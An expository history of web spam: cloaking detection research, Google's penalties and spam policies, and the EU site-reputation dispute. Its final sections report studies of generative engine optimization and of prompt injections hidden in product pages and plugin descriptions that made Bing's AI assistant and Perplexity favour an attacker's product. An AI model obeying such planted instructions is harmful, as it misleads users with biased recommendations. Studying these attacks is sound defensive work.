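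*Cloaking and Redirection* (Wu and Davison, 2005) uses the term syntactic cloaking for consistently sending crawlers different content from what browsers receive, and semantic cloaking for differences that manipulate rankings. An online shop may add a code to every link to follow a customer from page to page, but leave the codes out for crawlers. This is syntactic but not semantic cloaking, and it helps the search engine, which might otherwise register a change to the page on every visit. A page that sells iPods uses semantic cloaking if it adds the names of cameras and laptops and the phrase "cheap plane ticket" only for crawlers.

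Some cloakers took over another site's place in the results. Castillo and Davison describe the "302 attack", named after the code for a temporary redirection. The spammer's page redirected crawlers to a reputable page. Until about 2005, search engines treated the two addresses as copies of one page and might list either one. If they listed the spammer's, people who searched for the reputable page's content landed on the spammer's site, which showed them spam instead of redirecting them.

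### The four-copy test

To allow for pages that changed between visits, Wu and Davison's program fetched each page four times, alternately as Googlebot and as Internet Explorer, and reduced each copy to the set of words it contained. It then counted the words that appeared in both crawler copies but neither browser copy, plus those that appeared in both browser copies but neither crawler copy.

A headline that changes on every visit appears in only one copy, so its words don't count. A block of keywords that the server sends only to crawlers appears in both crawler copies, so each of its words counts unless it also appears in the browser's copy.

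Small totals can still arise by chance. In one of Wu and Davison's examples, a server picks one of four pictures at random for each request, and the crawler gets the same picture twice while the browser never gets it. If the choices are independent, the probability of this or the reverse is 15/64, or nearly a quarter. Wu and Davison therefore flagged a page only if the total was more than eight words. In a sample they checked by hand, about 90% of the flagged pages did treat crawlers and browsers differently, and the test found 88% of all the pages that did.

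They ran the test on 47,170 pages from Google's top 200 results for 257 popular queries and flagged 4,083, about 9%. They estimated 3% for a broader set of 250,000 pages, which they collected by following links to and from the results of other queries.

Wu and Davison looked at 100 of these 4,083 pages and judged that 33 manipulated rankings and 35 were acceptable, but could not classify the other 32. The doubtful cases included sites that sent crawlers a full page and people a login form. If the 100 were typical, between 3% and 6% of the results for popular queries used cloaking to deceive the search engine.

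In *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), Wu and Davison trained a program to recognize deceptive cloaking. They labelled 1,285 pages by hand, of which 539 were deceptive. The program used 162 measurements of each page, including the number of words and links in each copy, how much two copies sent to the same kind of visitor differed, and how much the crawler's copies differed from the browser's. The program was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of examples. On pages not used in training, 93% of those it flagged were deceptive, and it found 85% of the deceptive pages.

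### Cost and manners

Downloading four copies of every page was impractical for an index of billions, so Wu and Davison added a filter before the classifier that needed only two, one fetched as a crawler and one as a browser. The filter dropped a page unless the crawler's copy contained more than a few words that were missing from the browser's copy. They tested it on 4.4 million pages from the Open Directory, a volunteer-edited web catalogue. The filter kept 8.3% of the pages, and only those needed two more copies, so the whole test took about 9.5 million downloads instead of 17.5 million.

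After correcting for the classifier's errors, Wu and Davison estimated that nearly 52,000 of the pages, just over 1%, used semantic cloaking. The directory's editors had accepted these pages, possibly because they saw only what the servers sent to people. When Wu and Davison tried to do without the two extra copies, the share of flagged pages that were actually deceptive fell from 91.5% to 77%.

Even with the filter, the test needed more than twice as many downloads as an ordinary crawl to find cloaking, which about one page in a hundred used. Castillo and Davison called repeated requests for every page "simply infeasible" for a search engine. They suggested the search engine could test a sample of suspicious pages, or compare the copies it already collected when it refreshed its index.

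A crawler that posed as a person by calling itself Internet Explorer also broke a widely accepted rule. Crawlers are supposed to identify themselves so that site owners can see who is visiting and turn away crawlers they do not want. The disguised crawler broke this rule at every site it tested, and most of those sites were honest. Wu and Davison's requests also never came from Google's addresses, so they missed pages that showed their crawler version only to those addresses. Their figures are therefore probably too low.

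Najork, one of the researchers who had looked for statistical traces of spam, patented a way around both problems in 2005. A toolbar in people's browsers would send the search engine a fingerprint of each page they saw, and the engine would compare it with the crawler's copy. Because the fingerprints came from real users, the engine would not need to disguise anything. Pages that changed often would still cause false alarms.

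### Hiding from investigators

Wang and Ma (2006), in *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking*, describe spam pages that had a third version for anyone who might be investigating them. A message-board page on a University of Virginia site gave crawlers keyword-stuffed text. People who clicked on it in search results saw drug advertisements. Anyone who entered the address directly, as a suspicious search-engine employee might, saw a message that the page did not exist. Other spam pages showed such visitors a notice that the page had already been deleted for abuse, or sent them to a bogus spam-reporting site that asked for a name and e-mail address.

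Wang and Ma of Microsoft used this caution to catch the spammers. Their program opened each suspicious address twice, once through a search result and once directly, and compared the websites where the browser ended up. Honest site owners have little reason to treat the two visits differently, so a consistent difference was almost always a sign of spam. Rotating advertisements and failed connections caused some false alarms, which they reduced by repeating the comparison. They found more than 10,000 spam pages this way.

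### How long cloaked results lasted

Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, studied how much cloaking reached search results and how quickly search engines removed it. Every four hours, their crawler, Dagger, collected popular queries from Google, Alexa and Twitter. It also ran a fixed list of 230 queries about medicines every day. For each query, it took the top 100 results from Google, Yahoo and Bing, then visited each page twice, first imitating a person who had clicked on the result and then imitating Googlebot.

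Dagger ruled out innocent pages in three steps. It first discarded pages whose two versions were nearly identical, almost 90% of the total. It then compared the version served to a person with the snippet, the short excerpt that a search engine prints under each result. The snippet comes from the copy that the real crawler received, so the researchers could see part of that copy without access to Google's network. Finally, Dagger compared the structure of the two versions' code, because a blog's text may change daily while its layout stays the same. The researchers checked 317 flagged Google results and found that 29 were benign, though even these sent crawlers and people different content.

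A cloaker who checked network addresses could tell that Dagger was only posing as Googlebot. Wang and colleagues argued that Dagger would still detect the cloaking, because the server had to send it some page. The scam page would expose the scam, and a harmless page would differ from the one people received. In a test on 20,000 cloaked pages, more than half checked addresses, and Dagger had caught them all. But the sample seems to have consisted of pages that Dagger had already flagged, in which case it could not include any that Dagger had missed.

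From March to August 2011 Dagger examined more than 47 million search results. Until early May, an average of 1.1% of Google's results for trending queries were cloaked, compared with 0.8% of Yahoo's and 0.25% of Bing's. For queries about medicines the figures were 9.4%, 7.7% and 4.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rates for medicines to the time spammers have. The names of medicines stay the same, so spammers can work on a page's ranking for months, whereas interest in a celebrity may last a few days. Cloaked results for trending queries were mostly far down the list, with 4.7 times as many in positions 91 to 100 of Google's results as in the top ten, while those for medicines were spread evenly.

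On Google, nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending queries dropped out of the top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of all results. Another 25% dropped out over the next six days, leaving about a third after a week. Cloaked results for medicines lasted longer, with 30% gone after two days, compared with 45% for trending queries. Some of these pages may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to cloaking, but they disappeared much faster than ordinary results did. Even so, over 80% of the pages were still cloaking a week later. The researchers concluded that cloaking would be profitable as long as 12 hours of visitors from popular queries brought in more than it cost to get a page ranked.

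### A botnet under little pressure

Many of these results came from one operator. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker studied GR, a botnet of hacked websites that the operator controlled from a central server. It took them about 40 attempts to get the code from the owner of a hacked site. The code showed Google's crawler a page about a popular subject, with links to other hacked sites, so the botnet was also a link farm. It sent people who clicked on a Google result to a scam, often fake antivirus software. Other visitors, including the site's owner, saw the original page.

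The researchers followed GR for nine months from October 2011. They saw an average of 695 active sites, and only 1,497 different ones in total. E-mail spam botnets, by contrast, had tens or hundreds of thousands of machines and could gain and lose thousands in a day. More than half of the sites that eventually left GR had been in it for over two months. If the usual server disappeared, the code could look for a new one at a series of backup addresses. Nobody had registered any of these addresses, which suggests that the operator had never needed them. The researchers warned nearly 70 site owners, and seven removed the code.

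Google reacted faster than the site owners, but still left the operator time to make money. GR was most active during ten days in late April 2011, when the number of its results for newly targeted queries rose from 374 to 1,089 within 24 hours, excluding those Google had marked as dangerous. Google took more than 48 hours to start bringing the number down. GR accounted for 58% of the cloaked results that Dagger found for trending queries during those ten days.

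A loss of income seems to have hurt the operator more. In the summer of 2011 the FBI acted against the fake antivirus business, and from July to October hardly any of GR's results led to a scam. The operator later tried selling pirated software and clicks on advertisements, but was never as active again. The timing does not prove that the FBI's action caused the decline, though the operator's switch to other scams fits that explanation. If the action was the cause, it worked like the nofollow tag, by taking away the reward for spam.

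### Ten cloaking services and a better detector

Wu and Davison had ended their 2005 paper by asking for a search engine to work with. Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, who published *Cloak of Visibility* in 2016, had that advantage because most of them worked at Google. They searched underground forums for the most discussed cloaking software and obtained ten packages, priced from $167 to $13,188. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's network address, User-Agent and Referer. Three packages used the same list of 54,166 search-engine addresses, which its supplier updated twice a day for $350 a year. Another listed over 51 million addresses belonging to security companies, hosting firms, universities and others. Nearly all the packages could also generate keyword-filled pages for the crawler, either on their own or with an add-on.

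Invernizzi and colleagues built a system that visited each page three times with each of 11 combinations of browser and network. The networks included Google's own, a data centre, home connections and mobile phones. The system compared the text, pictures, layout, subject matter and network traffic from these visits. To account for how much a page normally varies, it divided the differences between two kinds of visitor by the differences between repeated visits of the same kind. Wu and Davison had used four copies for the same purpose, but 33 visits gave a much better estimate of normal variation.

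The researchers then trained a classifier on 75,079 addresses from popular websites, which they assumed to be honest, and 19,867 addresses of counterfeit luxury shops already known to cloak. It was 95.5% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest pages. Scripts that sent the visitor to a different site were one strong clue, appearing on 41.8% of the cloaked pages and 0.62% of the others.

The researchers applied the classifier to 135,577 unlabelled addresses from Google. It flagged as cloaked 11.7% of the top 100 search results for luxury brands and 4.9% of advertisements that targeted people interested in weight loss or popular mobile apps. About half of the cloaked advertisements showed different content depending on whether the visitor's browser ran scripts, compared with 22% of the cloaked search results.

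Invernizzi and colleagues expected cloakers to adapt and proposed, much as Najork had, to let people's browsers supply the second view. A search engine could attach a short digest of the crawler's copy to each link, and the browser would warn the user if the page it received was very different. On a news site, the digest might already be out of date and cause false warnings. In another version, browsers would report to the engine what they received, but spammers could then send false reports to get honest pages removed.

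### How many flagged pages would be guilty

The accuracy of 95.5% says little about what would happen if a search engine used the classifier, because accuracy depends on the mixture of pages. About 21% of the labelled pages came from the cloaking shops, so a program that never flagged anything would have been right 79% of the time. The more useful figures are that the classifier caught 82.0% of the cloaked pages and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the honest ones. If a fraction *p* of all pages are cloaked, the share of flagged pages that are guilty is

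0.82*p* / [0.82*p* + 0.009(1 − *p*)]

The table applies this to 10,000 pages.

| Share of pages that are cloaked | Cloaked pages | Cloaked pages flagged | Honest pages flagged | Share of flagged pages that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7%, the rate flagged in luxury searches | 1,170 | 959 | 79 | 92% |
| 2% | 200 | 164 | 88 | 65% |
| 1.1%, Google's trending queries in 2011 | 111 | 91 | 89 | 51% |

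The classifier is equally good in every row, but where cloaking is rare, there are more honest pages to flag by mistake and fewer cloaked pages to find. If 2% of pages are cloaked and a search engine removes every flagged page, about a third of its removals will be mistakes. A journal that screens manuscripts for hidden instructions to an AI judge has the same problem if few authors use them.

These shares are approximate. The 11.7% is the proportion of results that the classifier flagged. The true proportion of cloaked results would be about 13% if the classifier's error rates were the same as on the labelled pages, but they may have been different. Invernizzi and colleagues found that some of the supposedly honest pages contained cloaked advertisements and that many of the shops labelled as cloaking did not cloak, so the classifier was probably more accurate than its scores indicated. However,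 its examples of cloaking came from luxury shops, so it might do worse on other kinds of spam.

### Samples of risky queries

Researchers mostly looked for cloaking where they expected to find it, because repeatedly fetching millions of ordinary pages would have been mostly wasted effort. Cloaking was more common where there was more money to be made. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Chellapilla and Chickering that found cloaking in 6% of results for popular queries and 10% for the queries that earned the most from advertising. Even among searches for medicines, the share of Google results that were cloaked varied widely. It was 61% for "viagra 50mg canada" and 7% for the median query.

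Averages over such queries cannot measure how much of the web was cloaked, or how often someone with an ordinary question met a cloaked page. The studies also counted results rather than visits, and a result in position 95 gets few clicks. They missed pages the search engines had already removed, so they cannot show how many spammers tried cloaking and failed. A single botnet could supply more than half of the cloaked results for ten days, so a measurement from one month may not predict the next month's level well.

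No comparable count of cloaking in search results seems to have appeared since 2016. More recent studies have covered ordinary sites. *UA-Radar* (2023) loaded the home pages of 11,252 domains 24 times each in three browsers, half the time with the usual User-Agent line and half with the word "None" in its place. It too fetched repeated copies under each identity to discount ordinary changes, but it studied how websites adapt to browsers, not deception. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) varies the identity that an AI agent declares and measures how much of the web changes with it.

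## 2002 to 2025: published rules, penalties and ranking changes

A search engine that finds a cloaked page can ignore the trick and rank the page on its other merits, move the page down, or remove the whole site from its index. Website owners need to know in advance which practices are punished and how to recover from a punishment. Google combines published rules, automatic demotion and penalties that its staff impose.

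### Public rules and private criteria

Google's spam policies describe each forbidden practice and give examples. They forbid cloaking, hidden text, keyword stuffing and links created mainly to manipulate rankings, and they now cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers.

They also list exceptions. A newspaper may show the crawler a paywalled article if the crawler sees what a subscriber would see. Designers may put text behind tabs, or add text that only blind people's screen readers pick up. A firm may buy links as advertising if it marks them "nofollow" or "sponsored", which stops them from passing on ranking credit. Perkins's 2001 test would exempt all of these practices, because it exempted anything that a search engine had permitted in writing.

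Google's list of offences is open-ended, because the company says it may act against any type of spam it detects. Its policies reveal little about how it detects spam. Castillo and Davison found in 2011 that search engines' public guidelines were similarly terse and overlapped only moderately, and that outsiders did not know in detail which guidelines the engines' own assessors followed. Search companies have a good reason to keep their detection methods secret, because if one announced that it flagged titles of 24 words or more, spammers would write titles of 23. But an honest owner whose site drops in the results often cannot tell from the published rules whether the site broke one.

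### Automatic demotion and manual actions

Programs do most of the enforcement. When a program lowers a site's ranking, the owner usually gets no message and has no decision to appeal. The site can recover without a request once the owner has changed it and the programs have recalculated its score, as the Google engineer Matt Cutts explained under the 2006 blog post *Recent reinclusions*.

A manual action is a penalty that Google's staff impose after reviewing a site. It can affect one section or the whole site, and the affected pages either rank lower or disappear from the results. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for website owners. To have the penalty lifted, the owner removes the spam and files a reconsideration request.

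Users and rivals can also report spam, and rivals know the market and have a strong motive to look. Google says it uses these reports to improve its detection systems, so a report may have no visible result. One reader of Cutts's blog complained in 2006 that about five reports of a network of more than 20 nearly identical domains had had no effect. In its webspam report for 2019, Google said it had received nearly 230,000 spam reports and acted on 82% of those it processed.

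### BMW, Ricoh and a smaller car site

In early 2006 a page on BMW's German site used the German word for "used car" more than 40 times. Google's crawler read this page, but when people clicked on it in the search results, their browsers immediately ran a script that opened a different page, with pictures of new BMWs. Bloggers noticed, and on 4 February Cutts announced in *Ramping up on international webspam* that Google had removed bmw.de from its index and would soon remove ricoh.de, the German site of an office-equipment maker, for similar reasons.

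BMW denied that the pages were manipulative. According to Multichannel Merchant's *Google's Catch-and-Release of a Few Black Hats*, a BMW spokesman also complained that Google had acted without contacting the company, two days after BMW had taken the pages down. Both sites were back within days. Cutts had said that Google would want to know who had made the pages and to hear that it would not happen again, but neither Google nor the companies disclosed whether Google had received this information.

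Google had removed a smaller firm, automobile.de, from its index in mid-January for using the same trick with the same word. The firm said it deleted the pages immediately, but it was still missing when BMW returned. Other owners of small sites told similar stories in the comments under Cutts's post. One wrote that their site had been missing since August and had never broken a rule, and that Google had not replied to a reinstatement request made in November. Nobody outside Google could check these accounts, and some of the sites may have contained spam that their owners didn't mention or know about.

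Cutts answered that Google had to weigh removing spam against removing sites that many people look for by name. Search Engine Watch's *Google Bans BMW Germany, Ricoh Germany* had predicted BMW's quick return for this reason. Someone who searches for "BMW" and cannot find bmw.de gets worse results, so the penalty hurt Google's users as well as BMW, whereas hardly anyone would miss a small car site. The argument is sound for users, but it meant that a famous company could expect a shorter penalty than an obscure one for the same offence.

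One commenter thought that BMW had suffered more, because newspapers around the world reported its removal. Cutts pointed to tools that would help every site owner equally, such as a program for finding technical errors, and said that Google had begun to email owners when it found violations.

### J.C. Penney

In February 2011 The New York Times reported that J.C. Penney, an American department-store chain, had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". An expert working for the newspaper found thousands of links to Penney's site that used such phrases as anchor text. They were on hundreds of sites, most of which had nothing to do with clothes or furniture. Somebody had evidently paid for the links, but Penney said it had neither authorised nor known about them.

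After the New York Times asked Google about the links, Google took manual action against J.C. Penney. The retailer fell from first to 68th in the results for "living room furniture" between 7 and 9 p.m. on a Wednesday. The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011) reports that Penney fired its search consultants, SearchDex. The site regained its rankings about three months later.

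The advertising network Chitika had found that, on average, 34% of the traffic from a Google search went to the first result, about twice as much as to the second. Penney had held first place for many popular products over the Christmas season, when American shops do much of their business.

Madisonian's *Black Box Search vs Black Hat Publicity Hounds* (2011) took up the newspaper's question of why Google had failed to catch the campaign by itself. Google told The Times that it had found violations connected with Penney's site three times before, most recently in November, and had lowered the site's rankings each time. It had not gone back to check whether the violations had continued. The Week's *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam* quotes two commentators who sympathised with Google. One thought that any automatic ranking would attract people who try to game it, and the other said that tens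 of thousands of sites were doing the same as Penney. If the second was right, penalising one well-known retailer did little about the rest unless it deterred them.

### How often a search engine has to catch cheats

Suppose that a site gains *G* from spam if nobody detects it and loses *L* if the search engine catches it, and that the chance of detection is *p*. On average the site can expect

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

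This is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 40 the threshold is 20%, so an engine could make cheating unprofitable by catching just over one cheat in five. Ntoulas and colleagues, who built the text-based spam classifier of 2006, similarly held that a search engine does not have to find all spam, only enough to change the balance of profit for spammers.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the cheat has to lose. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

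| Who cheats | Gain *G* | Loss *L* | Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that loses its rankings for months | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| A famous firm that is back within days | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| A spammer who can abandon the domain | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Penalties worked best against firms that depended on a single, established site. A spammer with a thousand cheap domains lost almost nothing when one was penalized, so penalties worked only if the search engine found nearly all of them.

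Even that may not be enough, because spam can earn money before the engine finds it. If the spammer in the last row has already earned 5 when caught and loses a domain worth 1, the spammer still makes a profit of 4. In this case the engine has to detect spam sooner, as with the cloaked pages that Wang and colleagues tracked, because detecting more of it does not help.

The formula also assumes that whoever decides to cheat bears the loss. But a consultant who buys links for a client collects a fee, while the client's site takes the penalty. Google addressed this problem by demanding to know who had made the doorway pages, its term for pages like BMW's. Several of Cutts's readers wanted Google to also publish the names of such consultants. He replied that Google usually had not done so, but that he would pass the suggestion on.

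### Panda and Penguin

Some sites annoyed users without breaking any spam rule. Content farms paid writers small sums for large numbers of shallow articles on whatever people were searching for. In February 2011, less than two weeks after the report on Penney, Google introduced a ranking change later called Panda. It ranked sites lower if they copied material or offered little of use, and higher if they had original research and analysis. The change applied at first only in the United States, and Google said it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries.

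Two of the engineers responsible, Cutts and Amit Singhal, explained the method to the magazine Wired. Google showed sites to outside assessors and asked them questions such as whether they would give each site their credit card number. Engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from those they did not. The programs could use these features to classify sites that no assessor had seen.

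Google checked Panda's results against data from its recently released browser extension, which let people block sites they disliked. It had not used this data to build Panda. Panda lowered the rankings of 84% of the several dozen sites people blocked most often. The figure comes from Google and does not measure how many good sites also fell. Google also warned that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the ranking of the rest, including good articles.

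In April 2012 Google followed with Penguin, which targeted sites that did break its rules through keyword stuffing or manipulative links. Google said an ordinary user might notice the change in about 3.1% of English queries, and in 5% of Polish queries because Polish results contained more spam. These percentages, like the 11.8% for Panda, measure how many searches had visibly different results, not how many sites lost visitors or how often the new results were better.

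### Innocent sites and planted links

PageRank relied on links because a page's owner did not control the links pointing to it. For the same reason, a suspicious link is weak evidence against the owner. Once Google began demoting sites for bad links, a firm could buy such links to a competitor's site and wait for Google to penalize it, a tactic that marketers call negative SEO (search engine optimization). Google had once told site owners on its help pages that a competitor could do almost nothing to harm their ranking. In 2012 it changed the wording to say that it worked hard to prevent such harm.

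In October 2012 Google introduced the disavow tool, which lets site owners upload a list of links they want Google to ignore. Google treats the list as a strong suggestion. Owners could disavow links that others had planted to harm their sites, but they had to find those links themselves, possibly among many thousands of others. The tool also helped firms that had bought links and could not get them taken down. There seems to be no public count of how often planted links harmed anyone, and Google has long maintained that such harm is rare.

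Sites could take a long time to recover from Penguin because Google recalculated its effects only occasionally. A site that cleaned up its links shortly after the late 2014 run had to wait almost two years for the next one. From September 2016, Penguin ran continuously and mostly discounted bad links instead of demoting whole sites.

This made planted links much less useful for attacking other sites, but it also lowered the risk of buying links for one's own site. If a firm pays 3 for links that would bring in 10, it gains 7 when they work and loses only 3 when Google ignores them. By the formula, Google has to recognise more than 70% of such purchases to make them lose money on average.

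False accusations weaken deterrence in another way. If an engine wrongly punishes a fraction *q* of honest sites, honest owners can expect to lose *qL*, and cheating stops paying only when

*p* > (*G* + *qL*)/(*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10, *L* = 40 and 5% of honest sites punished, the threshold at which cheating stops being worthwhile rises from 20% to 24%. Raising the penalty *L* to 90 lowers the threshold to 14.5% but raises the average honest site's expected loss from 2 to 4.5.

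Sites have also lost most of their visitors because of ranking changes that were not meant as punishment. Google began a series of ranking changes called the "helpful content" updates in 2022, and in October 2024 it invited some independent publishers to a meeting after the updates. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* reports that Google's staff acknowledged that the changes had unintentionally hurt good sites but offered no compensation or quicker recovery.

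People can also abuse complaints. Google removes pages after valid copyright complaints and demotes sites that attract many of them. In March 2026 somebody used a bogus complaint to get an investigation by the trade magazine Press Gazette removed from Google's index, and Google restored it the following day. PPC Land's *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (2026) connects the case with people who buy news brands and fill them with gambling links.

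### Learned detection and the rules of 2024

Google had used machine learning against spam for years, and in 2018 it launched SpamBrain, a system that learns to recognise spam from examples. It reported that SpamBrain found nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020. The increase could reflect better detection, more spam or both. From December 2022 Google also used SpamBrain to find sites that bought links and sites set up to sell them, and it stopped counting those links in its rankings.

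On 5 March 2024 Google announced three new policies. The first, on "scaled content abuse", forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older rule had focused on automatically generated text, but generative AI made it hard to tell how a page had been written. The new rule applies however the pages were made, whether a language model wrote them or a program assembled them from other sites. Whether pages break the rule depends on their purpose and value to readers, much like the definitions of spam proposed two decades earlier by Perkins and by Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina. Google expected the policies and a simultaneous ranking change to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, and later put the reduction at 45%.

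The second policy covers buying expired domains for their existing reputation, a trick spammers had used since at least the early 2000s. Google's examples include casino pages on a former elementary school's site.

The third, the site reputation policy, covers sites whose reputations are still in use. Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its domain. A payday lender can therefore pay a respected publisher to host its page, which then ranks better than it would on the lender's own site. Marketers call this "parasite SEO". Google began enforcing the policy in May 2024, entirely by manual action, and the early penalties mostly hit coupon sections and sponsored articles. At first, the policy exempted publishers that closely supervised such material. PPC Land dates the end of this exemption to November 2024.

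### Rankings as opinion

Site owners who thought a penalty was unjust sometimes sued. In 2002 Google lowered the PageRank of Search King, an Oklahoma company that sold advertising links on other people's high-ranking sites. A federal court accepted that Google had done so deliberately, but dismissed the suit in 2003. It held that a PageRank score is an opinion about a site's significance, that nobody can prove such an opinion false, and that the First Amendment protects it.

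In February 2017, as Search Engine Roundtable reported, another US court sided with Google over spam penalties. Google had removed hundreds of the plaintiff e-ventures Worldwide's sites from its index. The court compared Google's choice of what to list with a newspaper editor's choice of what to print.

These rulings let Google act quickly against spammers who could otherwise have delayed each penalty by suing. They also left innocent American site owners with little recourse besides the reconsideration request. Google's own description of its work doesn't fully fit the legal argument, because Google promises in its site reputation rules to base its review on "objective factors", which an owner would expect to be able to dispute.

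### The European Commission and borrowed reputations

Publishers could also challenge Google's site reputation policy under European law. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest online platforms to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms to businesses that depend on them, and fines for a breach can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation of the policy. JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's concern that the policy affected a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". News publishers had complained that Google was demoting them for sponsored sections and commercial partnerships that helped to pay for journalism.

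Google's *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* called the investigation misguided. It argued that such spam misleads users and ranking systems into treating whoever paid for the page as a trusted publisher. It added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable and consistently applied. Both sides had a point, since a newspaper's coupon page can be useful and openly commercial but may still outrank a better coupon site only because of the newspaper's reporting.

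Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced the result in August. According to its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since 30 August. Google may instead treat the section as separate from its host, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Manual actions still affect searches made elsewhere, so the same page can now rank differently in Paris and New York.

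A coupon section that can no longer rank on its host site's reputation may end up about as low as one that Google has demoted. But the publisher risks only the advantage that reputation gave it, and keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. Like Penguin's practice of ignoring certain links, this approach harms innocent sites less than demotion does, but it also deters less abuse.

The revised rules also disclose more about how reviewers decide. Reviewers check whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether anyone takes responsibility for the content, and whether copies appear elsewhere. Google says it would probably leave alone a coupon section that a newspaper's staff had helped to select and linked from its main page. Outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oils that a business publication had copied from a marketplace. Publishers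 can plan around these examples much more easily than the brief guidelines of 2011. They can also meet some of the criteria by adding an editor's name and matching the site's typeface, without changing the offers.

Site owners in the European Economic Area can now expect faster answers to reconsideration requests, with more of the reasoning behind each decision, and can take disputes to an outside procedure. Small site owners had asked for replies and explanations in the comments on Cutts's 2006 post.

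The Commission's intervention drew some criticism. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) defended the original policy as a measure against low-quality pages that exploit another site's ranking. Lars Lofgren, a content strategist quoted by PPC Land, objected that the Commission was protecting large publishers' income from spam while independent sites that had lost everything got only a meeting. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* noted that the change covers only manual demotions and does not affect the automatic systems that do most of the ranking.

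The Commission called the change a "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor how Google applied the new version, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission did not seem to have announced that the case was closed.

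## 2023 to 2026: search spam reaches AI-generated answers

A penalty moves a page down a list of links, but users still choose which links to open. AI search engines search the web, have a language model read some of the pages, and show a written answer with a few citations. ChatGPT's search function, Perplexity, and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary results all work this way. The model acts as an AI judge when it decides which pages to use and which products to recommend, and the text it reads was written by the pages' owners.

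### How an AI answer is built

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines ten AI search engines and divides their work into three phases. The system first interprets the question, decides whether it needs to search, and usually rewrites the question as one or more search queries. It then sends these queries to a search engine or a database, scores the pages it gets back and keeps the best. Finally, a model writes an answer from those pages and adds citations.

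Suppose someone asks an AI search engine which camera to take on a hiking trip. To appear in the answer, a camera maker first needs its page to be among the search results, although the system may search for words that the user never typed. The maker then needs the model to prefer its camera to the others on the pages it retrieves, and can try to achieve this with persuasive text or a prompt injection. Neither works if the search does not return the page, and even a page that is always returned may lose to a better one.

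*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, warns against confusing retrieval with citation. The chance that an answer cites a page is the chance that the system retrieves the page, multiplied by the chance that the model then cites it. If the system retrieves a page in 2% of searches and the model cites it in 20% of those cases, the page appears in 0.4% of answers. Doubling the citation rate to 40% raises this only to 0.8%. Most experiments measure only how often the model cites a page once it has been retrieved.

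### Generative engine optimization

In *GEO* (2023), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for writing or altering web content so that AI-generated answers cite or recommend it. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave Google's top five results to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and had it write an answer with citations. They then rewrote one of the five sources in one of nine ways and compared the answers.

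The paper's main measure was the share of an answer's words that the model credited to a source, with more weight on words near the beginning. An unaltered source had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing other sources to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The relative increase from adding quotations, about 41%, is the main basis for the paper's often-repeated claim that these methods can increase visibility by "up to 40%".

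Martinez points out that the 40% gain does not mean a page becomes 40% more likely to appear in ChatGPT's answers or gets 40% more visitors. The experiment gave the model all five sources, so it could not measure whether a search would find them. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, a commercial product, but they uploaded the texts as files, so that test could not measure this either. Because the five shares always add up to 100%, a gain for one source also reduced the combined share of the others. Adding citations to the lowest-ranked source raised its share by 115% and lowered the top-ranked source's share by 30%.

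The experiment did not strictly require the added statistics to be true. Real figures make a page more useful to readers, so adding them is not spam under either of the older definitions. A page with invented figures may benefit just as much if the model does not check them. Martinez would judge such changes by whether they are truthful, preserve the original meaning, disclose what they should and contain no hidden instructions.

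### Preference manipulation

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested deliberate deception on commercial AI products. They put 50 pages about fictitious cameras, books and news on their own website and added hidden or visible text to some of them. Then they asked Bing's AI assistant or Perplexity to recommend a product from that site. They use the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that makes a model favour one party's product.

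Without an attack, Bing recommended both of two similar cameras every time. When one camera's page contained a prompt injection, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing already recommended the attacker's camera every time, so the attack worked by removing the rival from the answer. In a test against real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, an injection raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%.

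An explicit instruction was the most effective method, but sometimes a page only had to address the model by name and praise the product. The researchers also manipulated the descriptions of plugins, which are outside tools that a model can choose to call. Wildly exaggerated claims in these descriptions helped even without an instruction, but modest praise did not. A filter that removed every embedded command would therefore miss some of these attacks. Text on a website other than the product's own could also promote the product or discredit a rival.

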